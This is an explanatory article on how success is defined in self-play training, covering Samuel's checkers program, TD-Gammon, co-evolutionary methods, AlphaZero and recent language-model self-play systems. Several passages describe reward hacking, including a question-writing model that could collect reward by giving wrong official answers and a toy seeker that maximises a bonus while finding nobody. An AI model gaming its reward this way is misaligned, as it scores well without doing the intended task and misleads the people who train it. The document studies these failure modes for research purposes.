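# Defining success in self-play training

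## What counts as success in self-play

In self-play, an artificial agent trains with or against copies of itself, earlier versions of itself, or other agents that learn alongside it. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program learned this way. Researchers have since applied the method to backgammon, Go, poker and video games, and more recently to language models, which play games against themselves or write problems and then try to solve them. Self-play is appealing because the agent always has an opponent of about its own strength, so nobody has to supply a teacher or a library of expert games.

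A designer has to decide what the agent should get better at, and usually has in mind a behaviour, such as searching thoroughly or reasoning carefully, that they can't write as a program. They instead write a rule for scoring and a rule for who plays whom, and the agents learn by trial which strategies score well against each other. The strategies that survive are those that these rules favour, whether or not the designer would have wanted them. Because the opponents keep changing, the designer may not be able to tell from the scores alone whether the agents have learned the intended behaviour.

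### One round of the loop

Most self-play is a form of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Training changes the agent's policy, which is the rule it uses to choose actions and is now usually a neural network. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for language models that goes through the whole cycle in a simple form.

A round starts with one model taking both seats in tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a three-card form of poker) or a small negotiation game. An instruction at the start specifies which seat it is in. On each turn, the model writes its reasoning and then a move.

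The players receive no score until the game ends, when the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1, or both get 0 for a draw. This score is the reward, which training pushes an agent to increase. The two rewards always add up to zero, so the game is zero-sum.

Next the learning algorithm updates the policy, making the winner's moves somewhat more likely and the loser's less likely. Both sets of moves came from the same network, but the first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage unrelated to skill, so the result can depend more on who moved first than on how well each side played. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running average of the reward for each seat in each game and subtract it from each result. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its results on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

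The last step is to choose the next opponents. In SPIRAL, the updated model plays both sides again, and the cycle runs for 400 updates. The drawback is that the opponent changes whenever the learner does, so the learner has to keep adapting to a new opponent. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) describes a common alternative, in which the opponent is drawn from a pool of past versions at the start of each episode (one complete play of the game), with an adjustable amount of extra weight on recent versions. The opponent stays fixed during the episode, so the learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem.

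*A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, 2020) presents the general loop as an algorithm: draw opponents from a pool, play, update the policy, revise the pool, and repeat. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a version with one more step, which evaluates the policies in the pool and uses the results to recompute which policies should play each other.

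### Where the designer defines success

A designer defines success in the reward, in the rule for keeping versions and choosing opponents, and in a test outside the game. The reward and the rule make up the success measure, meaning everything that decides which behaviour training keeps. The outside test does not affect training or belong to the success measure unless the designer uses it to pick which version to release.

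*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) clearly illustrates all three with a system that teaches a language model to research questions using a search engine. The same model plays two roles. As proposer, it receives an answer, such as a person's name, looks up facts about it, and writes a question that should have that answer. As solver, it sees only the question, runs its own searches, and makes several attempts. The solver receives a reward of 1 for each correct attempt, and the proposer's reward is the fraction of attempts that fail.

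The proposer is meant to write harder and harder questions. But it could also collect the full reward by writing questions whose official answer is wrong, since no solver could match that answer. This would be reward hacking, which means scoring highly on the reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. Lu and colleagues left the reward unchanged and filtered the questions instead. Before a question enters the game, the solver tries to answer it using the proposer's search results, and the system discards the question if the solver's answer doesn't match the official one.

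Even this filter let some bad questions through. A proposer that had read five biographies could ask which subject was born earliest, which is easy with the five pages in hand but hopeless for a solver that has to search a whole encyclopedia. The researchers therefore added four unrelated documents to the search results, which made such questions less likely to pass. With no filter, the trained model averaged 49.5 out of 100 on general question-answering benchmarks and 36.7 on questions that need several steps of research. With the filter and the four extra documents, it averaged 60.0 and 41.6.

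Those benchmarks test the model outside its self-play training. The complete method raised one 7-billion-parameter model's average score across seven of them from 41.5 to 49.5. The benchmarks are not wholly independent of the training, because both use a language model to decide whether two answers match, and a quirk in how such models judge could affect both.

That the choice of opponents is also a definition of success is less obvious, and the clearest demonstration comes from a toy game. Hernandez and colleagues trained agents on ten-round matches of rock-paper-scissors in which the players remember the last three rounds. They compared several ways of running the pool while keeping the game, the reward and the learning algorithm the same:

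- When the opponent was always the newest copy, the agent learned to beat its immediate predecessor and went round in circles, winning against some older versions and losing to others.
- When the opponents came from the more recent half of the agent's history, it tended to beat versions from that half and to lose to versions just outside it.
- When the opponents came evenly from the whole history, each version beat most of the earlier ones, which is close to what steady improvement would look like.
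- When the opponents came from the whole history with more weight on recent versions, the circling came back.

These win rates come from a single training run per method, which the researchers call representative of many, and rock-paper-scissors is extremely prone to circling between strategies. Still, the reward can't explain the differences. Beating an agent's latest version is a different goal from beating all of its versions so far.

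Some outside tests, such as those in *Search Self-play*, use tasks from beyond the game. Others stay inside the game and change the opponent. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) separates progress against an agent's own past opponents from progress against opponents from a different run of the same experiment. The second check is stricter because the agent has never met those opponents. A simpler option is to test against hand-written players. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015) mentions a poker experiment that added such players to the pool. They didn't play especially well, but they were a useful yardstick because they never changed.

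### Scores against an opponent that is also learning

A win rate depends on both the player and the opponent. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) reports results for the same language agent against several opponents. The agent won 56.59% of its games against a player that moved at random and nearly 50% against itself. Against a program that looks ahead by simulating the rest of the game, the agent won 35.24% when the program could run few simulations and 5.40% when it could run many.

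In self-play, the opponent matches the learner's skill by design, so the win rate is a very poor measure of that skill. A policy that plays an exact copy of itself in a symmetric game scores 50% whether it is strong or weak.

The SPIRAL experiments show that a model can improve while its win rate in self-play stays flat. Liu and colleagues tested their model against the version from 16 updates earlier. It won 52.3% of the time at update 16, 51.7% at update 128 and 50.9% at update 384. Yet in the main experiment, self-play on the three games raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning from 34.0% to 44.5%. A model trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, raised its win rate from 0% to 37.5% and then 62.5%, but gained less on the benchmarks. The researchers conclude that it had learned the weaknesses of one opponent.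 The win rate alone could not have shown this, because it would also rise if the model were improving more generally. Not all of the 10.5-point gain is due to self-play, since imitating expert games took the same model to 39.7%.

The score inside the game can fall while the agent improves. In *Search Self-play*, the solver's reward rose at first and then dipped slightly, while its accuracy on held-out questions kept rising. Lu and colleagues attribute the dip to the proposer learning to write harder questions. When they froze the proposer and trained only the solver, the solver's reward climbed quickly to about 0.9, but its held-out accuracy rose and then declined, so judging by reward alone would favor the worse run.

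But a flat line can also mean that neither side is improving. Small wins lead to overall improvement if the game is transitive, meaning that if policy A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Rock-paper-scissors is not transitive, so an agent can beat its predecessor three times in a row and end up with the strategy it started with. Writers on evolution use the term Red Queen effect for the general pattern in which each side's adaptation cancels the other's. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) describes how this pressure can keep a population varied, but can also trap both sides in oscillations without lasting progress. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) gave their hide-and-seek agents separate test tasks partly because reward can't distinguish equal improvement on both sides from stagnation.

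### The closet and the attic

A game small enough to solve by hand shows how a reward for one player ends up changing the behaviour of the other. A hider picks either a closet or an attic. A seeker then searches one of the two, once. Searching the closet always finds a hider who is there. The attic is cluttered, and searching it finds a hider who is there only half the time. The seeker's chance of success is therefore:

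| | Seeker searches closet | Seeker searches attic |
|---|---|---|
| Hider in closet | 1 | 0 |
| Hider in attic | 0 | 1/2 |

Mathematicians call these search games. *Optimal Pure Strategies for a Discrete Search Game* (Bui and Lidbetter, 2023) studies a larger, related game in which the hider can choose from any number of boxes. Each box has its own probability that a search will find a hider inside, and the searcher keeps looking, trying to find the hider as early as possible.

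Suppose the seeker gets 1 for finding the hider, the hider loses 1, and nothing else counts. No fixed choice is stable. If the hider always used the closet, the seeker would always search there, so the hider would move to the attic, the seeker would follow, and the hider would move back. Both players have to mix their choices, as in hiding games generally. *Optimal Hiding with Partial Information of the Seeker's Route* (2026) makes the same point about a game in which the seeker visits several locations in turn. The stable point is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

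Let h be the share of games in which the hider uses the attic, and s the share in which the seeker searches it. Searching the closet succeeds with probability 1 − h, and searching the attic succeeds with probability h/2. If one of these were larger, the seeker would do better by always making that choice, and it would stop mixing. So at equilibrium they must be equal:

1 − h = h/2, which gives h = 2/3.

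The hider's side works the same way. The risk in the closet is 1 − s and the risk in the attic is s/2, so

1 − s = s/2, which gives s = 2/3.

The hider uses the attic two-thirds of the time, the seeker searches it two-thirds of the time, and the seeker finds the hider in 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 of games. Each player's probabilities come from the equation that makes the other player indifferent.

Now suppose the designer wants seekers that search the attic more, since that is where they do badly, and pays the seeker a bonus of 0.5 every time it searches there, whether or not it finds anyone. Against a hider that never learned, this would work: the seeker would search the attic every time. Against a hider that does learn, the seeker's condition becomes

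1 − h = h/2 + 0.5, which gives h = 1/3.

The bonus doesn't change the hider's risk in either place, so the hider's condition is the same and s stays at 2/3. The seeker searches the attic no more often than before, even though the designer now rewards it for doing so. The hider, however, now uses the attic half as often. The seeker still finds the hider in one game out of three, but the seeker's average reward has doubled, from 1/3 to 2/3.

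Strictly speaking, the game is no longer zero-sum, because the bonus comes from outside it. Subtracting the bonus from the hider's payoff would make the game zero-sum again without changing any of these frequencies, since the hider would lose the same amount wherever it hid.

For any bonus b below 1, the same equation gives h = 2(1 − b)/3. When b is above 1, the players no longer mix strategies. Searching the attic always earns the seeker more than 1, and searching the closet never does, so the seeker always searches the attic. The hider therefore always hides in the closet, and the seeker never finds the hider.

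| Bonus for searching the attic | Hider uses attic | Seeker searches attic | Seeker finds hider | Seeker's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 |

The bottom row is a pure case of reward hacking because the seeker with the highest reward in the table finds nobody. The choice of outside test also matters here. Against a hider that uses the attic two-thirds of the time, the equilibrium of the original game, that seeker finds the hider in 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 of games. A good seeker would do no better, because that hider's mix makes every way of searching equally successful. Testing the seeker against a hider that stays in the closet would reveal the failure. This is why we measure a policy's exploitability, or how much it loses to the opponent best suited to beat it.

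All these numbers are equilibrium frequencies, and training may not reach them. The seeker's overall chance of success is (1 − h)(1 − s) + hs/2. Suppose both players learn in small steps, with the hider adjusting h and the seeker adjusting s in whichever direction helps them, at a speed proportional to the gain. With no bonus, h then changes at the rate 1 − 3s/2 and s at the rate 3h/2 − 1. Both rates are zero at the equilibrium, (2/3, 2/3). From anywhere else nearby, h and s circle that point without getting closer to it. On the widest circle that fits, each player's use of the attic swings between 1/3 and 1, while the seeker's success rate varies only between 1/4 and 5/12, so the score looks nearly flat even though the behaviour never settles. If the players update simultaneously in steps of a fixed size, as real training programs often do, the circle slowly widens.

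Both rates do average 2/3 over a full circle, though. This is one reason to train against a pool of past versions, an idea that goes back to fictitious play, a 1951 procedure in which each player responds to the average of everything its opponent has done so far. With a bonus above 1, training doesn't circle, because searching the attic gives the seeker a higher reward whatever the hider does. Training settles with the seeker in the attic and the hider in the closet.

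## Checkers, backgammon and co-evolution, 1959 to 2004

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes a checkers program that adjusted its evaluation of a position to match what it found by looking further ahead. It made these adjustments about 20 times in an average game, without waiting to see who won, and had no reward for winning.

### An evaluation that checks itself

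The program evaluated a position by measuring features of the board, multiplying each by a weight and adding up the results. The most important feature was piece advantage, the number of pieces the program had minus the number its opponent had, with a king counting as one and a half ordinary pieces. Other features included mobility and control of the centre. To choose a move, the program usually looked at least three moves ahead, evaluated the positions it could reach, and worked backwards, assuming each side would always take its best option. This produced a second evaluation of the current position, which Samuel called the backed-up score.

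The program learned by comparing the two kinds of score:

1. It evaluated the current position directly and saved the result.
2. After both sides had moved, it looked ahead from the new position and worked out a backed-up score.
3. It subtracted the saved score from the backed-up one. If the difference was positive, the first evaluation had probably been too low, so the features that had counted in the program's favour deserved more weight and those that had counted against it deserved less. If the difference was negative, the reverse applied.
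4. For each feature, it kept a running record of how often the feature's sign matched the sign of the difference, and set the weights from these records.

The program grades its evaluation using that same evaluation, which looks circular. Samuel argued that a crude evaluation does less harm the further ahead the program looks, because a good position tends to lead to an obvious advantage, such as an extra piece. He wrote that a perfect system of this kind would be equivalent to always looking ahead to the end of the game.

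But two scores can agree without either being any good. Suppose the program gives every position a score of 7. Every line of play then ends in a position worth 7, the backed-up score is also 7, and the difference is always zero. The evaluation passes Samuel's test perfectly and can't tell a winning move from a losing one. Samuel admitted this in a footnote, where his example was a program that simply counts the squares on the checkerboard. (Rewarding a language model for agreement among its own answers, a much later idea, has the same weakness.)

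Samuel solved this by fixing the weight on piece advantage so that learning couldn't change it. Capturing a piece then always raises the score, so the evaluation can't easily be constant. Samuel described this weight as one of the instructions that define the machine's task. If the programmer reversed its sign, the program would play give-away checkers, where the aim is to lose pieces, and learning would only make it better at that. Samuel wanted a program that won games, but the fixed part of his success measure rewarded gaining pieces, which usually goes together with winning in checkers.

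Samuel claims in a footnote that the fixed weight on piece count prevents the evaluation from becoming constant. Sutton and Barto, in the chapter *Applications and Case Studies* of their reinforcement learning textbook, doubt this, because the adjustable weights could in principle cancel the fixed one. The other features would have to track the piece count between them, which is plausible because Samuel himself called his list of features redundant. Sutton and Barto think the deeper problem is that nothing tied the evaluation to how games ended.

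Samuel used game results to decide which version to keep. In self-play the program acted as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights as it played, while Beta kept the same weights for the whole game. If Alpha won, or was ahead when the game stopped, Beta received a copy of Alpha's weights. If Beta won, Alpha got a black mark, and after three of these the program set Alpha's largest adjustable weight to zero. Samuel saw this as a way to jolt Alpha out of a set of weights that any small change would make worse. Sutton and Barto suggest that Alpha's weights may instead have drifted toward evaluations that were consistent with each other but had little to do with winning. Samuel's published results are compatible with both explanations.

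Alpha won 16 of the first 28 self-play games and lost 12. The program had come close to what Samuel called better-than-average play, but its learning was still unstable, and at least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point. One cause of the instability was bad play by the opponent. A blunder made the backed-up score jump, and the program adjusted its weights as if its earlier evaluation had been too low. Samuel made the program change its weights less in such cases. He also stopped Beta from copying Alpha after a single win, which could be luck, and required a majority of wins instead.

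In the next 28 games Alpha did much better, winning 18, losing 4 and drawing 6. Samuel warned that the two sets of results were not strictly comparable, because Beta now copied Alpha less often. This was partly by design and partly because a programming error switched the copying off for some of the games.

A second learning method in the same work, which stored positions along with their backed-up scores, had a different problem. Two kings against one is a winning position almost regardless of where the pieces stand. A program that scores every possible move as a win has no basis for choosing one that makes progress. Samuel fixed this by shrinking the score a little for every move of delay, which made the program favor faster wins when it was ahead and slower losses when it was behind. Several of his early attempts at learning had failed because they lacked this "sense of direction".

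### TD-Gammon learns from the final result

Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, kept the idea of comparing successive evaluations but tied the last one to the result of the game. In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro (1992) counts Samuel's program among the forerunners of this method, called temporal difference learning.

TD-Gammon used a neural network that took in a backgammon position and estimated the probability of winning from it. The reward was zero at every step except a win. After each move, the program computed an error:

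error = estimate for the next position − estimate for the current position

At the end of the game, the actual result replaced the next estimate. The program then changed the network's weights to reduce the error, also adjusting its estimates for earlier positions in the same game.

A network can no longer avoid error by giving every position the same value. If it estimates 0.5 throughout, its error is zero until the last move, when it is wrong by 0.5 whoever wins. Correcting this error raises its estimates for positions just before a win and lowers them for positions just before a loss. In later games, training uses these better estimates to correct the estimates for the positions before them, and so on back towards the opening.

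According to Sutton and Barto, the first version of TD-Gammon had no expert strategy built in, although Tesauro had carefully chosen the 198 numbers that represented the board to the network. It started with random weights, and its first games could last thousands of moves before one side won, more or less by accident. After about 300,000 games against itself, it played roughly as well as the best earlier programs. One of those was Tesauro's own Neurogammon, which had learned from a large collection of expert moves and had won a computer backgammon title in 1989.

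Later versions added expert features and a short look-ahead. Version 1.0 lost to strong human players by 13 points over 51 games, version 2.1 lost by 1 point over 40 games, and version 3.0 won by 6 points over 20 games. These samples are small for a game with dice, but later analysis of individual decisions also favoured the program over top humans, and leading players adopted some of its opening moves.

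### Games that teach neither side

Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, suspected that much of Tesauro's success was due to backgammon itself. To test this, they replaced his learning rule with about the simplest alternative they could find. They started with a champion network whose weights were all zero. Then, many thousands of times, they made a slightly altered copy, played it against the champion, and changed the champion if the copy won.

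The rule for changing champions turned out to be the hard part, because backgammon involves so much luck that a poor challenger would sometimes beat a good champion and undo its progress. So Pollack and Blair played the games in pairs, using the same dice rolls with the sides swapped, and moved the champion's weights only 5% of the way towards those of a winning challenger. The challenger at first had to win three games out of four, then five out of six after 10,000 rounds, and seven out of eight after 70,000.

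The resulting player won about 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program trained on human preferences. Pollack and Blair then ran the experiment ten more times with the same timetable, and only one run produced a competitive player. In the other nine, the bar had gone up before challengers were winning often enough. When Pollack and Blair kept the game, network and mutations the same but raised the bar only once challengers were succeeding more than 15% of the time, all ten runs produced competitive players.

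Pollack and Blair concluded that Tesauro's learning method had helped but had not been essential. Tesauro disagreed. In *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* (1998), he tested his 1992 networks against Pubeval and found that they did substantially better than Pollack and Blair's players. His explanation was that the simpler method had learned only a linear approximation to good play, in which each feature of the board counts separately. The learning rule clearly mattered for how far self-play could go. Still, it is surprising that such a crude method made any progress. Funes, Sklar and colleagues describe backgammon as a success for an approach that had failed in most other cases.

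Pollack and Blair explain why self-play failed elsewhere by treating training as a second game, played between a teacher and a student on top of the game being learned. The teacher gains by exposing the student's weaknesses, and the student gains by avoiding correction. In their backgammon experiment, the challenger is the teacher and the champion is the student. The champion's weights change only when a challenger wins, so any habit that stops challengers from winning will survive, whether or not it is good play.

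A champion can keep its place by steering every game towards a draw. It can also keep playing the same narrow kind of game, so that challengers never reach the positions where it is weak. The two players can even trade wins by making terrible opening moves in alternate games, so that every pair of games finishes one all and the champion stays. These habits can persist without any planning by the programs because the selection rule has no way of removing them. Pollack and Blair call these outcomes mediocre stable states, and they are equilibria of the training game.

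Backgammon has no draws, and the dice keep pushing players into positions they didn't choose. It is also hard to lose on purpose early in a game, because the lead changes hands so easily. When Pollack and Blair replayed positions from their best network's games, they found that each side's chance of winning typically stayed between about 15% and 85% for as long as the two sides' pieces could still hit each other. Nearly every move could therefore affect the result, so the network had something to learn from.

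They also tested whether it mattered that the opponent was learning. Against a fixed weak opponent, the network improved quickly at first, then slowed as it began to win most of its games. Against a fixed strong one, it learned very slowly until it could win a reasonable share. Training against the current champion worked better than either, because the chance of winning stayed near one half throughout.

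Pollack and Blair's training counted only wins and losses, so it treated every loss the same, even though some losses in backgammon count double or triple. They list this among their player's weaknesses. Tesauro's 1992 tests also left out part of the game. Once a game became a pure race to remove pieces from the board, another program's algorithm chose both sides' moves. Tesauro noted that this kept his network from being penalized for having learned racing rather poorly.

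### Fitness against evolving rivals

Pollack and Blair kept one champion at a time, but most researchers in this tradition kept whole populations and improved them by simulated evolution, in which individuals with a higher score, called fitness, leave more copies, with small random changes. In co-evolution, an individual's fitness is its score against rivals that are also evolving. Fitness is therefore always relative, and the same individual can score well in one generation and badly in the next.

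Reynolds (1994), in *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag*, evolved players of tag and called it a key insight that competition alone could test their fitness, without an expert player. He took the idea from Pete Angeline's work on tic-tac-toe, where the players in each generation met in a knockout tournament and a player's fitness depended on the matches it won. A knockout with eight players takes seven matches, compared with 28 if everyone plays everyone else.

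Tag and tic-tac-toe need only one population. Pagie and Mitchell distinguish this from co-evolution with two populations, often called hosts and parasites, where each side's fitness depends on the other. They give two common reasons for expecting co-evolution to work better than ordinary simulated evolution: it makes evaluation more efficient, and it may adjust the task's difficulty automatically.

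The best-known example with two populations is Danny Hillis's 1990 work on sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparisons, each of which swaps the numbers at two positions in a list if they are in the wrong order. The aim is to sort every possible input with as few comparisons as possible. Cartlidge (2004), in *Rules of Engagement*, recounts that Hillis's ordinary evolutionary program produced substandard networks. He then added a second population of test lists, which gained fitness when the networks failed to sort them. The best network this produced used only one more comparison than the best network known at the time.

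A small example shows why evolving the tests could help. A sorting network can sort four numbers with five comparisons: positions 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 1 and 3, 2 and 4, then 2 and 3. Without the last comparison, it still sorts 8 of the 24 possible orderings correctly. If the designer's fixed tests all came from those 8, the broken network would get a perfect score. Test lists that gain fitness when networks fail on them will quickly move to the other 16 orderings, which expose the missing comparison.

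Karl Sims's 1994 creatures competed more directly. Sims evolved both the bodies and the control systems of simulated animals, and put them in pairs on either side of a cube. When time ran out, each creature's fitness depended on its own distance from the cube and on its rival's. If those distances are d₁ and d₂, the first creature's fitness is

f₁ = 1 + (d₂ − d₁)/(d₁ + d₂)

and the second creature's is the same with the distances swapped. Fitness lies between 0 and 2, and the two scores always average 1.

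A creature at distance 1 from the cube whose rival is at distance 3 scores 1.5. Halving its own distance would raise that to about 1.71, but pushing the rival back to distance 9 would raise it to 1.8. The formula therefore rewards blocking as well as reaching the cube, and creatures evolved that did both. It doesn't reward absolute skill, since multiplying both distances by ten leaves the scores unchanged. Two creatures that both end up very close to the cube, at equal distances, score 1 each, the same as two that never move.

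When opponents evolve too, it is very hard to tell from the fitness record whether anything is improving. In their work on simulated pursuers and evaders in the mid-1990s, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller took the best individual of each generation, made it compete against the best opponents from every earlier generation, and plotted the results on a grid. If there is steady progress, the current individual should beat all of the old opponents. If the populations are cycling through the same strategies, it should beat some generations and lose to others, which shows up as bands on the grid.

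The bands are sometimes hard to read. Cartlidge applied these plots to rock-paper-scissors and other simple games, found previously undocumented ambiguities, and concluded that researchers needed other kinds of plots alongside them. Miconi and Channon, in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, worked with descendants of Sims's animals and used a grid based on a master tournament, in which individuals from the whole run compete against each other. They argue that their version takes less computation than the original and reveals more.

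### Three number games

It is hard to tell why a run with simulated animals failed, because nobody knows how good the animals really are. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, avoided this problem by using numbers as players. An observer can see each player's true quality directly, while selection depends only on wins and losses.

In the simplest game, each player is a single number and the larger number wins. Two populations can get stuck even in this game, through a failure called disengagement. Say the hosts' numbers are all in the 60s and the parasites' are all in the 80s. Every parasite wins every game, so all the parasites have the same fitness, and so do all the hosts. A host with 69 is better than a host with 61, but their scores are identical, so selection between them is random.

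The problem gets worse if high numbers are hard to maintain. Suppose each player is a string of 100 bits and its number is the count of ones. In a string with 80 ones, a random flip is four times as likely to destroy a one as to create one. Without selection to remove the losses, the parasites drift back towards 50, and the hosts drift with them. *Caring versus Sharing* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2003) makes this point about disengagement in general. Populations that were close to optimal are likely to degenerate rather than stay as they were until the contest resumes.

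The next game gives each player two numbers and compares them only on the one where the players differ most. A player with (50, 10) beats one with (47, 12), because the first numbers differ by 3 and the second by only 2. As long as everyone in the population differs mainly in the first number, the second never affects the result, so mutations can lower it without being selected against. If a player with (40, 30) then appears, it beats the player with (50, 10), because the largest difference is now in the second number. The population has over-specialised, because selection acted on only one of the two skills.

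The third game compares players on the number where they differ least, and this small change makes it possible to go round in circles. Take three players:

| Player | First number | Second number | Beats | Because |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | B | the second numbers are closer, and 6 > 5 |
| B | 4 | 5 | C | the second numbers are closer, and 5 > 4 |
| C | 2 | 4 | A | the first numbers are closer, and 2 > 1 |

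A population that starts at C can move to B, then to A, then back to C, winning at every step. The last step lowers the total from 7 to 6. B is better than C on both numbers, yet the population has gone from B to C by way of A. This is cycling, the same problem that occurs in the rock-paper-scissors matches Hernandez and colleagues studied much later.

Each of these failures needs a different response. Scores in a disengaged population no longer carry any information. Over-specialised and cycling populations still produce informative scores, but from too narrow a set of opponents.

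### Sharing, a hall of fame and weaker parasites

In the 1990s, Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed two remedies that deal mostly with narrow sets of opponents. In the first, competitive fitness sharing, each opponent is worth one point, which is split equally among all the players who beat it. Suppose ten players face three opponents. Nine players beat only the first two opponents, and the tenth beats only the third. If each win counts as one point, the nine score 2 each and the tenth scores 1, so the tenth will probably die out. With sharing, the nine get 1/9 + 1/9, or about 0.22 each, and the tenth gets a full point, so the population keeps the only player that can beat the third opponent.

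The second remedy is the hall of fame. At the end of each generation, the program saves a copy of the best individual. New individuals play a sample of the saved champions as well as the current opponents, and their fitness includes both sets of results.

If the hall of fame in the third number game contains A, B and C, moving from A to C no longer looks like progress, because each of them beats one member and loses to another. A player with (5, 7) beats all three, so selection now favours a real improvement. Playing the hall takes extra games, so the program uses only a sample of it. The hall is also limited to strategies that the population has already found.

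Neither remedy does much about disengagement. If every parasite beats every host, sharing divides the points equally among the parasites, so they all still have the same fitness, and every host still has zero. A hall of fame might help the losing side by giving it some older, weaker opponents that it can beat, but it gives the winning side only more easy victories. Cartlidge and Bullock note that few existing methods addressed this problem, and they propose one aimed directly at it.

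Their idea comes from biology, where virulence is the harm a parasite does to its host. A parasite that kills its host too quickly may destroy its own means of survival. In an evolutionary program, the side with the easier job is the parasite, and the technique reduces its virulence by giving it a lower score when it wins too much. Test lists often have the easier job, since one awkward ordering is enough to make a sorting network fail.

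The procedure takes each parasite's score and divides it by the best score in its generation, giving a number x between 0 and 1. If the best parasite beats every host, x is simply the share of hosts that a parasite beats. The program then turns x into fitness using

f(x) = 2x/v − x²/v²

where v is the virulence the designer has chosen, between 0.5 and 1. The same formula can be written as 1 − (x/v − 1)², which makes it easier to see what is going on. Fitness is highest, at 1, when x equals v, and falls away equally on both sides.

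With v = 0.75, a parasite with x = 0.5 gets 1.333 − 0.444 = 0.889, one with x = 0.75 gets 2 − 1 = 1, and one with x = 1 gets 2.667 − 1.778 = 0.889. The most successful parasite in the population therefore leaves the same number of copies, on average, as one that does half as well.

| x | v = 1 | v = 0.75 | v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.889 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.938 | 1 | 0.750 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.889 | 0 |

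At v = 1, the ranking is the same as in ordinary co-evolution. At v = 0.5, the best parasite scores zero, the same as one that never wins. Between these values, selection favours parasites that lose to some hosts, which keeps the hosts' scores from all being the same. A host that beats a few parasites can then leave more copies than a host that beats none, so the hosts can catch up. In 1999, Colombano, Lohn and Stassinopoulos used a related rule that rewarded problems only when their difficulty matched the solvers' competence. Agents that set problems for language models now often receive similar rewards.

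The formula can't help once every parasite beats every host, because x = 1 for all the parasites and they all get the same fitness whatever the value of v. Reduced virulence has to act earlier, while the parasites still differ in how often they win. It also weakens selection for strong parasites, and a designer who sets v too low will select for weak ones.

Cartlidge tested the technique on number games and sorting networks, and reported that it reduced disengagement in simple and complex settings and outperformed the only known competing methods. The right value of v depends on how lopsided the contest is, which the designer may not know in advance, so he also tested a version that adjusts virulence during the run. Reduced virulence does not by itself keep a population diverse, so he combined it with techniques that do. The combination also counteracted over-specialisation and mediocre stable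 states.

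## Scoring only the result or rewarding the steps towards it, 2016 to 2019

DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which had learned partly from human games, beat a world champion at Go in 2016. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with random moves and learned only by playing itself, and its only reward was the result of each game. Researchers soon used self-play to train simulated wrestlers and teams in video games. Untrained agents could play these games for a very long time without doing anything that led to a win, so designers also rewarded them for steps towards winning. The designers then had to stop the agents from settling for those smaller rewards.

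### Nothing but the result

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero. The program's single neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a prediction, v, of how the game will end. Before each move, the program simulates many continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rates as likely or that have led to good predictions. It then picks a move according to how often it tried each one in the simulations.

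At the end of the game, the rules determine the result, z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network so that, for positions in the game, its predicted result, v, is closer to z and its move probabilities are closer to those from the search. The search compares moves using the network's predictions, so z is the only outside information about good play apart from the rules.

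This reward doesn't depend on pieces, territory or mobility. Samuel's checkers program had a fixed weight on piece advantage, and Stockfish, the chess program that AlphaZero played against, evaluated positions by features such as material and king safety. Such features are proxies for winning, and a program that maximizes material will sometimes keep a piece that it should have given up. Keeping a piece increases AlphaZero's reward only if it helps AlphaZero win. The main argument for a sparse reward, which is given only for the final result, is that an agent can't score well by doing something that merely resembles good play.

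AlphaZero played 100 games each of chess, shogi and Go against strong programs. In chess, it beat Stockfish 28 times and drew the other 72 games. In shogi, it beat Elmo by 90 wins to 8, with 2 draws. In Go, it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero with three days of training by 60 to 40. These matches show that rewarding only the result was enough to beat these programs, but not that it was the best choice, because Silver and colleagues did not compare AlphaZero with a version that received extra rewards.

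A sparse reward is also unusually practical in Go. Two beginners playing at random will still finish the game, and one of them will win. The learning algorithm therefore gets a win and a loss to compare from the first game, as in backgammon.

### Winning by half a point

AlphaGo Zero maximizes its probability of winning, regardless of the margin. It will choose a move that wins by half a point 96% of the time over one that wins by 30 points 95% of the time. When it is far ahead, nearly every move has about the same predicted result, so it barely favors strong moves over wasted ones.

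Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2019) write in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* that programs trained this way often make clearly weak moves once victory is assured, and occasionally lose enough of their advantage to change the result. A program with perfect predictions would foresee this in time to prevent it, but learned predictions have errors, and even small ones matter when the program is choosing between moves that all look like wins. Samuel had met the same problem with two kings against one.

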